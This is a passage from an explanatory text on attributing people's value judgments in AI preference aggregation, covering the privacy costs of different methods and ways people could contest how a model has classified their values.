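Attributing judgments more precisely usually requires more personal data. To sort people into camps or estimate their weights, a developer must link each person's judgments, and a long enough list could reveal that person's religion or politics. Halpern and colleagues need only the share of people who preferred each response, so they can discard identities. The correction to DPO falls in between because it links judgments only in pairs. Interviews for a moral graph may collect the most sensitive information, including personal stories about abortion.

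### Contesting an attribution

One advantage of single attribution is that anyone can understand the statement "you chose this response because of honesty" and can reject it if they disagree. This advantage is smaller when the statement is really a probability, because someone whom a model places in the honesty class with 61% confidence may not know what would count as a successful objection.

Contributions such as "+2 for honesty, −1 for kindness" give a person more detail to dispute. They might accept that honesty mattered but deny that they wanted a kinder reply. But the factors may be arbitrary, since another description of the same scores might not include kindness at all. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists auditing learned voting rules among the field's unsolved problems. A moral graph is easier to audit because auditors can trace each value to the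 people who expressed it and each arrow to the people who voted for it.

A developer could also let people contest an attribution by choosing again. If the chatbot has classed someone as caring only about honesty, the developer could show them X and Z side by side, without labels, for several prompts. If they usually choose Z, the chatbot should stop giving them X.
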